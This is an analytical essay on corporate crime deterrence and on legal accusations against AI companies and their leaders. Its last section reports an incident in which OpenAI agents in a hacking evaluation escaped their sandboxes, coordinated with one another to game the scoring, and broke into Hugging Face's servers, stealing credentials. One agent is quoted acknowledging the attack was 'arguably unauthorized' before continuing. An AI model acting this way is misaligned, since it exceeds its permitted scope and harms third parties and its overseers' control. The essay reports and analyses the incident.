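The reviewers calculated nine averages for punishment, including some for regions and for studies that followed their subjects over time. None was statistically significant. Of the 25 averages in the review, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result.

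The results on how regulatory policy affects companies contradict each other. The eight comparisons between groups show a large deterrent effect, while the 18 correlations average slightly below zero. Simpson and colleagues conjecture that companies may become defiant once regulators push hard enough.

Only the combined measures had a consistent effect, and it was small. The correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. The reviewers think it is promising for agencies to mix their methods, but the result may have another explanation. A study could be included in this group just because it merged managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection into one score. Such a score may measure the overall threat more accurately than a single question does, which would raise the correlation even if mixing methods had no extra effect.

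Two years later the same criminologists published a smaller analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which pooled 80 effects from 58 studies in the same four groups. Laws and punishment had no significant effect on companies. Regulatory policy did, but not consistently across types of study, and combined measures reduced offending by both individuals and companies. The criminologists concluded that regular inspections, with some cooperation or education, may reduce corporate crime substantially, and that a mixture of methods would probably reduce it most. The two papers don't independently confirm each other, since the same team was reviewing much the same research.

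CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, uses the 2014 review to rate corporate deterrence "Ineffective". For regulatory policy, it counts only the 18 correlations and leaves out the eight comparisons that showed a large effect. It also leaves out the combined measures. The rating is harsher than the review, which describes its findings as inconclusive.

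### Why punishment might work anyway

Neither average for the punishment of companies is statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out an effect. The five comparisons between groups have a 95% confidence interval from −1.10 to 1.50 standard deviations, which is compatible with punishment greatly increasing crime, greatly reducing it or doing nothing. The ten correlations have a narrower interval, from −0.02 to 0.18, which is still compatible with a modest effect.

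Most of these studies also weren't experiments. Regulators don't choose companies to inspect or fine at random, and they have good reason to concentrate on the worst ones. Suppose a regulator inspects dirty factories often and clean ones rarely. The inspections cut violations at each dirty factory from ten a year to seven, while each clean factory has two. A researcher comparing the groups will find more violations where there are more inspections, even though the inspections reduced violations.

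Enforcement also changes how many offences the authorities discover. If a crackdown cuts violations from 100 to 80 but raises the share that inspectors find from 30% to 50%, recorded violations rise from 30 to 40. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that official records may hide deterrence because they depend on somebody discovering the offence. In almost every comparison they could make, studies that used people's own reports showed stronger deterrence than studies that used official data.

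The threat of punishment may also have no effect until punishment is likely enough. If executives think they have a 1% chance of prosecution, raising it to 2% may change nothing, while raising it to 30% might change a great deal. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) describes a study of tax compliance by Klepper and Nagin that supports this. A simple test suggested fear of prosecution was irrelevant, but a test that allowed for a threshold suggested it was a very powerful deterrent.

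The legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij and the psychologist Adam Fine think earlier research may have missed a deterrent effect because corporate punishment was too rare. A new penalty also can't deter executives who haven't heard of it, and in *How to Punish a Corporation*, van Rooij and Fine write that corporate offenders often don't know how likely or severe the penalties are, and don't recognise major cases.

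The averages also combine studies of very different subjects. The 2014 review includes research on oil spills, nursing homes, tax compliance, customs corruption and fraud at car-repair shops. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (Rorie, Alper and colleagues, 2018), the same four criminologists used their own data to show why this is a problem. Averaging assumes that the studies measure the same thing in different ways. If fines deter oil spills but not price-fixing, the average effect of fines describes neither. Few of the offences resemble a chief executive knowingly committing a felony, so even a precise average would be a poor guide to whether punishment deters that.

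But some flaws in this research exaggerate deterrence. Studies of punishment that lacked statistical controls found stronger deterrence than studies that had them, and older studies mostly found stronger effects than newer ones. Experiments found weaker deterrence than other studies in the two groups where the reviewers could compare them. If the targeting of bad companies were the only thing hiding a strong effect, experiments should have found stronger deterrence. But many of the experiments are laboratory tasks or surveys about invented situations, so they don't settle the question either.

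I think such evidence would show at most that punishment probably deters some corporate crime, though nobody can yet say how much.

### Crime or harm?

The journal that published the 2016 analysis invited other criminologists to respond. Paternoster (2016), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, introduced the exchange and called the technical work competent. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the conclusions credible given the limits of the data, and thought more frequent inspections were particularly important. He argued that studies outside the analysis linking inspections to fewer injuries and accidents strengthen the case. He agreed that mixing methods works, but pointed out that nobody yet knew which mixture was effective, or how to combine punishment with persuasion.

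Braithwaite disagreed with the call for a single shared definition of corporate crime. He thinks researchers can reasonably study harm directly, because regulators care about compliance mainly as a way to reduce deaths and pollution. He is probably right when the aim is to judge a safety regulator. But a fall in injuries is weaker evidence about deliberate crime, because it doesn't show whether managers stopped knowingly breaking the law or just fixed dangers they hadn't noticed.

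Yeager, who had worked with Clinard on the count of corporate violations in the 1970s, describes something very close to the reassuring argument as the conventional view. His *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* (2016) argues that corporate behaviour responds less to legal threats than that view predicts. Individual consciences often have little influence in a complex organisation, so preventing crime depends more on the law, but the same complexity makes the law harder to apply.

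### Inspections, prosecutions and rewards

Individual studies are easier to interpret than the averages, but they also disagree. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) summarises the research on pollution. One study found that Coast Guard inspections and monitoring reduced spills, and that how often inspections happened mattered more than how severe the penalties were. Gray and Shimshack's review found that environmental enforcement deterred both the companies it targeted and others. But research on the Clean Water Act found little evidence that inspections or penalties stopped companies from offending again.

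Research on price-fixing is similarly divided, according to Smith and colleagues. Block, Nold and Sidak studied white bread prices before and after civil and criminal penalties, and found that tougher enforcement deterred both the punished companies and others. Simpson and Koper followed manufacturers that had already received antitrust penalties, and found that the penalties generally did not affect whether they offended again.

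Publicity also has a mixed record. Home-repair fraud in Seattle declined after courts convicted more fraudsters and punished them more severely, and officials announced the punishments in press releases. In an experiment on car-repair fraud, however, media attention and other interventions had no effect.

Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, reports promising evidence that inspections get managers' attention and lead them to prevent accidents. Prosecution also prompts preventive action, but more often at the organisation charged than at others. If fraud works the same way, convicting one chief executive may deter others less than prosecutors hope.

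Paying people who report crimes is another way to raise the chance of detection. The 2014 review has no separate category for such rewards, but it includes an antitrust experiment by Bigoni and colleagues that tested fines, leniency and rewards. The review records the result as a single effect of punishment, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.76). This is a clear deterrent effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

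The averages are also old. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020), in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, planned to add research from 2012 to 2018. Newer, better-designed studies could change the conclusions, especially about whistleblower rewards, which the earlier research hardly covered.

### Asking managers whether they would do it

Surveys can cover crimes that the authorities would never discover. Researchers give managers a short story, called a vignette, in which a manager breaks the law, and ask how likely they would be to do the same. The researchers change details of the story at random to see which ones affect the managers' answers.

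Paternoster and Simpson used this method in 1996 to study price-fixing, bribery, fraud and pollution. Smith and colleagues report that the threat of legal punishment or informal sanctions, such as losing other people's respect, mattered mainly to people who didn't think the act was very wrong. The size of the penalty made little difference to people with strong moral objections, perhaps because they didn't consider the crime at all. Respondents were more willing to offend if they thought the crime would benefit them or the company.

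Smith, Simpson and Huang tested a more detailed version of this idea. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do Stronger Laws Prevent Corporate Crime?*, they surveyed 78 people, including business students and managers at a large consumer goods company, using stories about price-fixing, pollution and bribery. The threat of legal action had no direct effect on respondents' willingness to offend. Their willingness depended on how unethical they thought the act was, and on what they expected to happen if other people linked them to it but the law didn't punish them. Respondents were also more willing to break the law if a supervisor ordered it.

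The legal threat still seemed to work indirectly, by making the act look more unethical and the other consequences look worse. A manager may refuse to fix prices because friends would be disgusted, but the friends may be disgusted partly because price-fixing is a crime. If the government stopped prosecuting it, that disapproval might fade.

In 2013 Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues surveyed a more experienced group, obtaining 237 answers from 161 people who had worked in business for an average of 27 years. Some worked for two large manufacturers. Most of the others called themselves executives, though their organisations were typically small. In one of the survey's stories, a manager ignored an order from the Environmental Protection Agency. In another, a manager deliberately released a toxic substance into a waterway at levels far above the legal limit. The researchers varied the company's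 finances, its ethical standards and whether a superior had ordered the offence, among other things.

In 70.5% of the answers, respondents said there was no chance that they would do what the manager did. The figure was 82.3% for the toxic release and 57.5% for ignoring the order. The most effective deterrents were credible legal penalties and the prospect of consequences from colleagues who found out, such as lost respect or a lost job. Unlike the 2007 survey, this one found a direct role for legal punishment.

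A study of actual chief executives found weaker evidence for deterrence. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) examined whether the heads of nursing homes complied with regulations more when they expected punishment. Only one measure of legal punishment had the expected effect, and they called the model "a stark failure". Deterrence worked no better for chief executives who owned the business, ran it for profit or had a weaker belief in the law.

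The last of these results seems to contradict Paternoster and Simpson, who found that threats worked best on people with weaker moral objections. But the two studies measured different things. Someone can have little respect for the law in general and still think bribery is wrong. Complying with nursing-home rules is also very different from deciding whether to commit a felony.

All the vignette studies are seriously limited because they measure whether people say they would commit a crime, not whether they do. Respondents may want to look honest, even to themselves. They also read a clear description of an offence, whereas a real executive may start with an optimistic sales forecast and not see a crime until much later. Respondents also don't face the pressure of being about to lose a company. Only three of the 48 manufacturers approached for the 2013 study agreed to take part, and one later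 withdrew. Companies with more to hide may have been more likely to refuse.

The surveys are also weaker evidence than a full experiment would be. The 2013 study randomly assigned the company's finances, but it asked respondents how likely their colleagues would be to find out about the crime and how serious the consequences would be. People who already find a crime unthinkable may assume that everyone else would react badly to it. In that case, fear of discovery would be correlated with honesty without causing it.

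Interviews also cast doubt on the assumption that executives weigh the penalties. *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* found that managers generally don't think about deterrence when making ethical choices at work. When they did, they considered legal punishment for offences like embezzlement and bribery, but not for other crimes committed on the company's behalf. This fits what Soltes heard from convicted executives.

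### Which executives can punishment deter?

The surveys suggest that the threat of prison adds little deterrence for executives who already think a crime is plainly wrong, because they would mostly obey the law even if they had less to lose. But this restraint depends on seeing the act as wrong, and excuses like those Sykes and Matza listed can change how executives see it.

At least in the surveys, an executive without a moral objection is more likely to respond to a threat. The best general evidence for the reassuring argument is a 1994 study by Nagin and Paternoster, which found that punishment deters people more when they have invested more in their personal and working lives. But the study wasn't about corporate crime. The nursing-home owners, who had their own businesses at stake, were also no easier to deter than other chief executives.

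The evidence for inspections is inconsistent, but it is better than the evidence for heavier penalties. Raising the chance of detection therefore looks more promising than imposing longer prison sentences that executives don't expect to serve. Executives who act without thinking, or who don't yet realise that they are committing a crime, may not respond to either, so someone else has to notice and stop them.

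Fear of colleagues' disapproval can strongly deter an executive from committing a crime, but colleagues who share the executive's excuse for it may make the crime more likely. A chief executive has less reason to fear losing the respect of their closest colleagues if those colleagues all think the company must win by any means.

Managers are more willing to offend when ordered to, which is also worrying because a chief executive is best placed to give those orders. Some employees will help with a crime they would never have started. But a chief executive usually needs their help, and employees who fear prosecution, or who think a colleague will report the crime, may refuse to take part even when the chief executive isn't afraid.

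## What crimes have AI companies and their leaders been accused of?

No court has convicted the head of a leading AI developer (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI) of a crime over the company's AI, and no prosecutor has announced charges against one. But prosecutors have charged the founders of several much smaller AI companies, and the big developers face criminal investigations in France and Florida, as well as many civil suits. The accusations involve very different states of mind. A founder who invents figures for investors knows they are false, whereas a chatbot can give someone harmful advice without anyone at the company knowing about it.

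### Founders accused of faking their AI

In April 2025, prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. Nate's app promised to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap, and Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help, except in a few "edge cases". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre were secretly making the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was "effectively zero percent".

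Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and the alleged evidence of that intent is unusually direct. Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger knew the rate, restricted access to the dashboard, told employees to keep the rate secret and falsely justified this by calling it a trade secret. If they can prove this, he can hardly argue that he was just optimistic about the technology. He had bought AI software and hired data scientists to improve it, so he may once have expected his claims to come true, but that wouldn't excuse telling investors that they were already true.

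The SEC (2025) brought a parallel civil case, alleging that Saniger raised more than $42 million by misleading investors. He pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). That plea is the latest reported step in the case.

In at least one similar case, a leader was convicted of a serious crime that he committed knowingly. Paul Roberts ran Kubient, a small advertising company that sold an AI tool for detecting fake clicks on adverts. Shortly before Kubient first sold shares to the public in 2020, it recorded about $1.3 million of revenue for using the tool to check another company's data, which it had never done. Roberts pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

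In 2024, the same prosecutors charged the founders of Joonko, a recruitment company, and AllHere, which made a chatbot for schools. Those charges mostly concern invented customers and revenue, allegations that could arise in any industry. The law presumes both founders innocent unless a court convicts them.

These cases show that people who run AI companies can commit ordinary fraud, but they are a poor guide to the leading developers. Hundreds of millions of people use the big companies' models, so nobody could secretly replace them with a call centre. The leaders of these companies would find it easier to mislead investors about things outsiders can't check, such as the results of internal safety tests. It is also easier to prove that the founder of a tiny company knew about a fraud than that the head of a large one did.

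### Grok's sexualised images

Users of Musk's social network X can ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs that other people have posted. Grok's image tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as reported in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Within weeks, people were using them to make strangers in photographs appear undressed.

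The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in the eleven days to 8 January 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports these figures from Oregon's complaint. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, but the true number is still very unlikely to be small. A sexualised image isn't necessarily illegal.

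#### The French investigation

Paris prosecutors began investigating X in January 2025, suspecting the company of manipulating its algorithm and fraudulently extracting data. In November 2025 they added complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of children, and in January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes made by Grok, according to Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X*. The suspicion about images of children, the most serious of these, predates the flood of Grok images and concerned what people were sharing on X.

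Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Prosecutors then summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. On 6 May the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026).

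Formal investigation, or *mise en examen*, is a step in French criminal procedure that comes earlier than an American indictment and doesn't send anyone to trial, although Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation Into Elon Musk's X* describes the prosecutor as seeking formal charges. An investigating judge can place someone under formal investigation only if serious or consistent evidence makes it likely that they took part in the offence. The suspect then gains rights, such as access to the file, and the judge can restrict their movements. The judge gathers evidence both for and against the suspects, then either sends the case to trial or drops it.

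A suspect normally has to appear before a judge to be placed under formal investigation. If Musk and Yaccarino refuse to appear, the judges could issue warrants, which would have the same effect. The judges don't have to do what the prosecutor asks.

French law defines an accomplice as someone who knowingly helps someone commit an offence, so carelessness isn't enough. Distributing sexual images of children as part of an organised group carries up to ten years in prison, which makes it comparable to an American felony. To convict Musk of complicity, prosecutors would have to show that he did something that helped the offence and knew it would.

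The public evidence for that is thin. Prosecutors say that in 2025 X replaced SAFER, a tool for detecting images of child abuse, with its own tool. Between June and October, X's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for suspected abuse, fell by 81.4%. A fall that steep suggests the new tool was missing a lot. But companies change suppliers for many reasons, and the figure doesn't show whether Musk knew about the fall or chose to ignore it.

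Prosecutors have also raised the more damaging suspicion that someone deliberately staged the deepfake controversy to increase the value of Musk's companies (Petrequin, 2026). In March, Johanna Brousse, the head of the office's cybercrime section, sent US authorities two reports, one of them to the SEC about possible market manipulation. The prosecutors have not published proof of such a plan, and US officials reportedly refused to help the French investigation.

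Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated. X said much the same after the police search. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 Brousse was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk, in a book about her work.

#### The American lawsuits

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026, and the public statements make the cases sound criminal. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, had "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (quoted in Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against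 SpaceX*, from Jones's office, accuses the company of promoting the product as safe while "knowingly failing to protect Virginians".

However, both suits are civil and rest on consumer-protection law. Oregon's suit names four companies as defendants, but not Musk. The state is seeking penalties, the return of profits and a court order.

Oregon alleges that xAI left out protections that are standard in the industry, including hiring people to attack the system before release, filtering both requests and results, and watching for new ways around the filters. It also alleges that the company promoted a "Spicy" mode, which turned images into sexualised video, to attract users away from competitors. In a class suit filed in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, doesn't use standard methods to remove sexual and abusive material from its training data, according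 to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

Oregon cites X and xAI's own reports of suspected child exploitation as evidence that the companies knew about the problem. They submitted 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026, an increase of 88%. These figures are better evidence of awareness than of guilt, because the law requires companies to report what they find, and a company that reports more may be detecting more. The quality of the reports is more troubling, because investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 that xAI sent from 2025 onwards. The rest lacked necessary information.

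The company replied that sexual content involving minors has "no place on X or in Grok". It said that the people who made such images had deliberately broken its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, that it had promptly tightened those safeguards, and that it screens every request and checks every image. The company was describing its current system, while Oregon's allegation that proper filters were missing is partly about the system at launch, so the two claims do not necessarily conflict. Oregon also cites later tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images in some circumstances.

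Baltimore had already sued xAI in March, alleging that the company broke the city's consumer-protection law by promoting Grok as safe, according to Insurance Journal's *Baltimore Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual ‘Deepfakes’* (2026). KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that four people who say Grok sexualised their images are pursuing a proposed class action in San José, and that xAI wants to halt the case and move it to Texas. Former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges in Sanford Heisler's *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that the company retaliated against him for urging stronger safeguards. If that is true, somebody at xAI had heard warnings. But it is one side's account in an employment dispute, and Kim's concerns also covered risks such as weapons of mass destruction.

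#### What would make it a crime?

Anybody who followed AI knew before the launch that people would try to make sexual images with such a tool. A leader who understood that risk and released the tool with weak safeguards could be reckless. It is harder to say whether the same leader acted knowingly. With millions of images being made, it may have been practically certain that some would be illegal, but as with the battery fires, it is unsettled whether that kind of statistical certainty counts as knowledge.

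American courts are also reluctant to treat a company as an accomplice just because it knows that criminals use its service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social networks had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's posts. Grok's position is worse in one respect, because it made the images itself rather than carrying material that others had made.

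The strongest case that Musk and his company knew what Grok was doing concerns early January, when it was already public knowledge. The company first took the image tools away from users who didn't pay. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The same day, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of children made by Grok, "literally zero". His statement is compatible with the Center's estimate, which covers all sexualised images, not only naked ones. A prosecutor trying to convict Musk would want to know what his staff told him during those two weeks, and whether he refused to act on it.

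### Training on pirated books

The lawsuits over pirated books contain much better evidence of what senior people knew. AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, and books are especially useful. Several companies took them from "shadow libraries", websites that offer millions of books without the copyright owners' permission.

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In a June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books in early 2021 and at least five million from the site Library Genesis that June, knowing they were pirated. Anthropic took at least two million more from another pirate library in July 2022. Alsup wrote that the company could have bought books but preferred to "steal" them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". Alsup didn't write that Amodei approved each download,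 but the phrase shows that Amodei was thinking about the trouble of acquiring books lawfully.

Anthropic argued that copying the books was fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Alsup ruled that training a model on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. A jury would have decided on damages, including whether the infringement was wilful, but Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, without admitting wrongdoing. The law allows up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so damages could theoretically have reached about $72 billion.

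Meta also used LibGen. According to an internal memo that emerged in a separate lawsuit by authors, Meta's AI team had approval to use LibGen for its Llama 3 model after an "escalation to MZ" (the initials of the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg). Another passage calls LibGen "a dataset we know to be pirated" and warns that press coverage could weaken Meta's position with regulators. One engineer wrote that downloading the files on a company laptop didn't feel right.

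Zuckerberg testified that he hadn't really heard of LibGen. The memo doesn't directly contradict him, since it doesn't specify what he was told or who gave the approval, but someone thought the decision important enough to escalate to the top of the company. Meta argued that its training was fair use, and in June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in its favour because the authors hadn't produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. He stressed that he wasn't declaring such training lawful in general, and he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

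Copying on this scale can be a felony. Under federal law, someone who wilfully infringes copyright for commercial gain can be imprisoned for up to five years if they make at least ten copies worth more than $2,500 in total within 180 days. Copying millions of books easily passes that threshold. But no prosecutor has charged either company or anyone who works there.

Prosecutors rarely explain why they don't bring a case, but having to prove that the infringement was "wilful" would be a large obstacle. Criminal copyright law is an exception to the usual rule that ignorance of the law is no excuse. In *United States v. Liu* (2013), the federal appeals court that covers California, where both companies are based, held that the defendant must have known that the copying was infringement. In a civil case, by contrast, recklessness is generally enough to prove wilfulness.

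So proving that someone knew the books were pirated does not prove a crime. A defendant who sincerely believed that the copying was fair use would lack the required mental state, and after these rulings such a belief can't be dismissed as absurd. But the rulings came years after the downloads, and the defendant must have held that belief when making the copies. Someone who privately thought the copying was illegal at the time couldn't rely on a lawyer's later argument that it might have been legal.

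Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a criminal copyright case. Based on the dates in Alsup's ruling, the ordinary deadline for Anthropic's 2021 downloads passed during the first half of 2026, and the deadline for its 2022 download is in July 2027.

These copyright cases come closest to showing how leading developers behave when the law is inconvenient. Senior people knew that the material was pirated, and the companies used it anyway. But the companies were relying on a plausible legal defence, and they probably risked lawsuits rather than arrests. A leader who takes that risk may still refuse to do something plainly criminal.

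### Florida and OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI and soon widened it to include possible criminal charges. He alleges that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, advised the accused gunman about weapons and ammunition, and about when and where he would find the most people on campus. Uthmeier said that if a person had given the same answers, his office would be charging them with murder.

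OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. It said the chatbot had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and had not encouraged violence.

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. In Florida, someone who helps with a crime is guilty of it only if they intended that crime to happen. A person who discussed ammunition with a future gunman might have guessed what he was planning. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that someone at OpenAI had the necessary intent, and there is no public evidence that anyone there wanted the shooting to happen or knew it was coming.

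Florida's manslaughter law might suit prosecutors better, because it covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which the state's courts treat as close to recklessness. Prosecutors would have to show that people at OpenAI knew ChatGPT was likely to help violent users and consciously disregarded the danger. They would also have to prove that its answers helped cause the deaths, which is difficult if the gunman could have found the same information with a search engine. Even a conviction for culpable negligence would not meet the definition of knowingly committing a serious crime.

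On 1 June 2026 Uthmeier also filed a civil suit that names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. In September he made a further filing in that case to prevent OpenAI development, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). A judgment against Altman could cost him his own money, but being sued doesn't mean that Florida has accused him of a crime.

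A group of state attorneys general has also opened a joint inquiry into OpenAI. Such inquiries usually concern consumer protection, and many end with the company paying a settlement and changing its practices, without a court ruling on anyone's intent.

### Sorting the cases

The table leaves out the suits over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who didn't run an AI company.

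| Matter | Furthest criminal step | Civil claims | Is the head of a leading developer accused personally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubient | Conviction | SEC case | No |
| Nate | Charges; founder pleaded not guilty | SEC case | No |
| Joonko and AllHere | Charges against both founders | SEC case against Joonko's founder | No |
| X and Grok in France | Judicial investigation | Not the subject of the investigation | Yes, Musk |
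| Grok in the United States | No charges announced | Suits by states, a city and individuals | Not in Oregon's suit |
| Pirated books | No charges announced | Anthropic settled; Meta won on training | No, but court records discuss Amodei and Zuckerberg |
| Florida and OpenAI | Investigation | State suit | Yes, Altman, in the civil suit |
| Joint state inquiry into OpenAI | None announced | Inquiry | None announced |

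Among these cases, one criminal investigation and one civil suit target the head of a leading developer personally, and the only person convicted ran a small advertising company.

The absence of convictions is only slightly reassuring. Suppose the heads of the five leading developers each have about a 1% chance per year of knowingly starting a fraud, the rough rate calculated earlier for chief executives in general. The chance that at least one of them had done so in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be about 20%. If a third of frauds come to light, the chance that one had been discovered would be only about 7%, and the chance that prosecutors had brought charges would be smaller still. So there would probably be no convictions even if these five people were no more honest than other chief executives.

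The long list of civil claims is equally weak evidence against the leaders. Large companies attract lawsuits whether or not their leaders are criminals, and AI companies have given regulators, authors and politicians many reasons to sue. Internal documents from Anthropic and Meta are more informative. They show that senior people knowingly used pirated material, in an area where the law was unsettled and prison was unlikely.

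## Was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face a crime, negligence or neither?

People at Anthropic and Meta chose to download pirated books, so the legal argument is about what they believed at the time. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify because there is no public evidence that anyone chose it. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it deliberately. No prosecutor has announced charges. Several civil suits accuse OpenAI of knowing about the danger, but the knowledge they allege is not what a prosecutor would have to prove in a hacking case.

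### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym in which an agent has to break into software provided for the purpose. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. In KQED's summary, OpenAI told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

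Many of the exercises may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 exercises included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examine the agents' records at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands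 on Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and copied private code and data.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it investigated in response to an alert on 19 July, connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and told the public the next day.

The outside researchers are a good source on what the agents did, but not on what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's account. Most of what the public knows about the staff's state of mind therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how it looks.

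### No sign of an order

A person who deliberately used an AI agent to break into Hugging Face would be easy to convict in principle. Federal law treats someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes an old case from England in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife was not convicted. The same reasoning could apply if an AI agent were in the wife's position, but only if a human had deliberately used it to commit the crime.

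OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions in the Hugging Face case, and nothing public contradicts it. OpenAI did want its agents to hack, but only the targets it had given them, and telling them to hack those targets was not an order to breach Hugging Face.

### What the hacking law requires people to know

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if, for example, the person did it for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000.

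Justice Department guidance requires proof that the accused knew, when accessing the computer, the facts that made the access unauthorised. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, which quotes this guidance, Johnson (2026) asked Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, how it applied to AI agents. Bailey said he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. If OpenAI's account is accurate, he is surely right, because nobody at the company knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until a week after the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a hacker and security expert, similarly said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law applies only to someone who knowingly hacks a website.

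One provision of the CFAA covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they first accessed the computer intentionally and without authorisation. That doesn't help prosecutors here, because carelessly letting software loose on other people's computers isn't intentional access.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, seemed to take a tougher view at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He suggested replacing the words "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the incident. He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

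He is right about how the documents would look. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and risky, then went back to trying to find a solution. If an employee had written that in an email and then joined the break-in, prosecutors could have used the email to prove the mental state the crime requires. OpenAI would usually be criminally liable for the employee's crime too.

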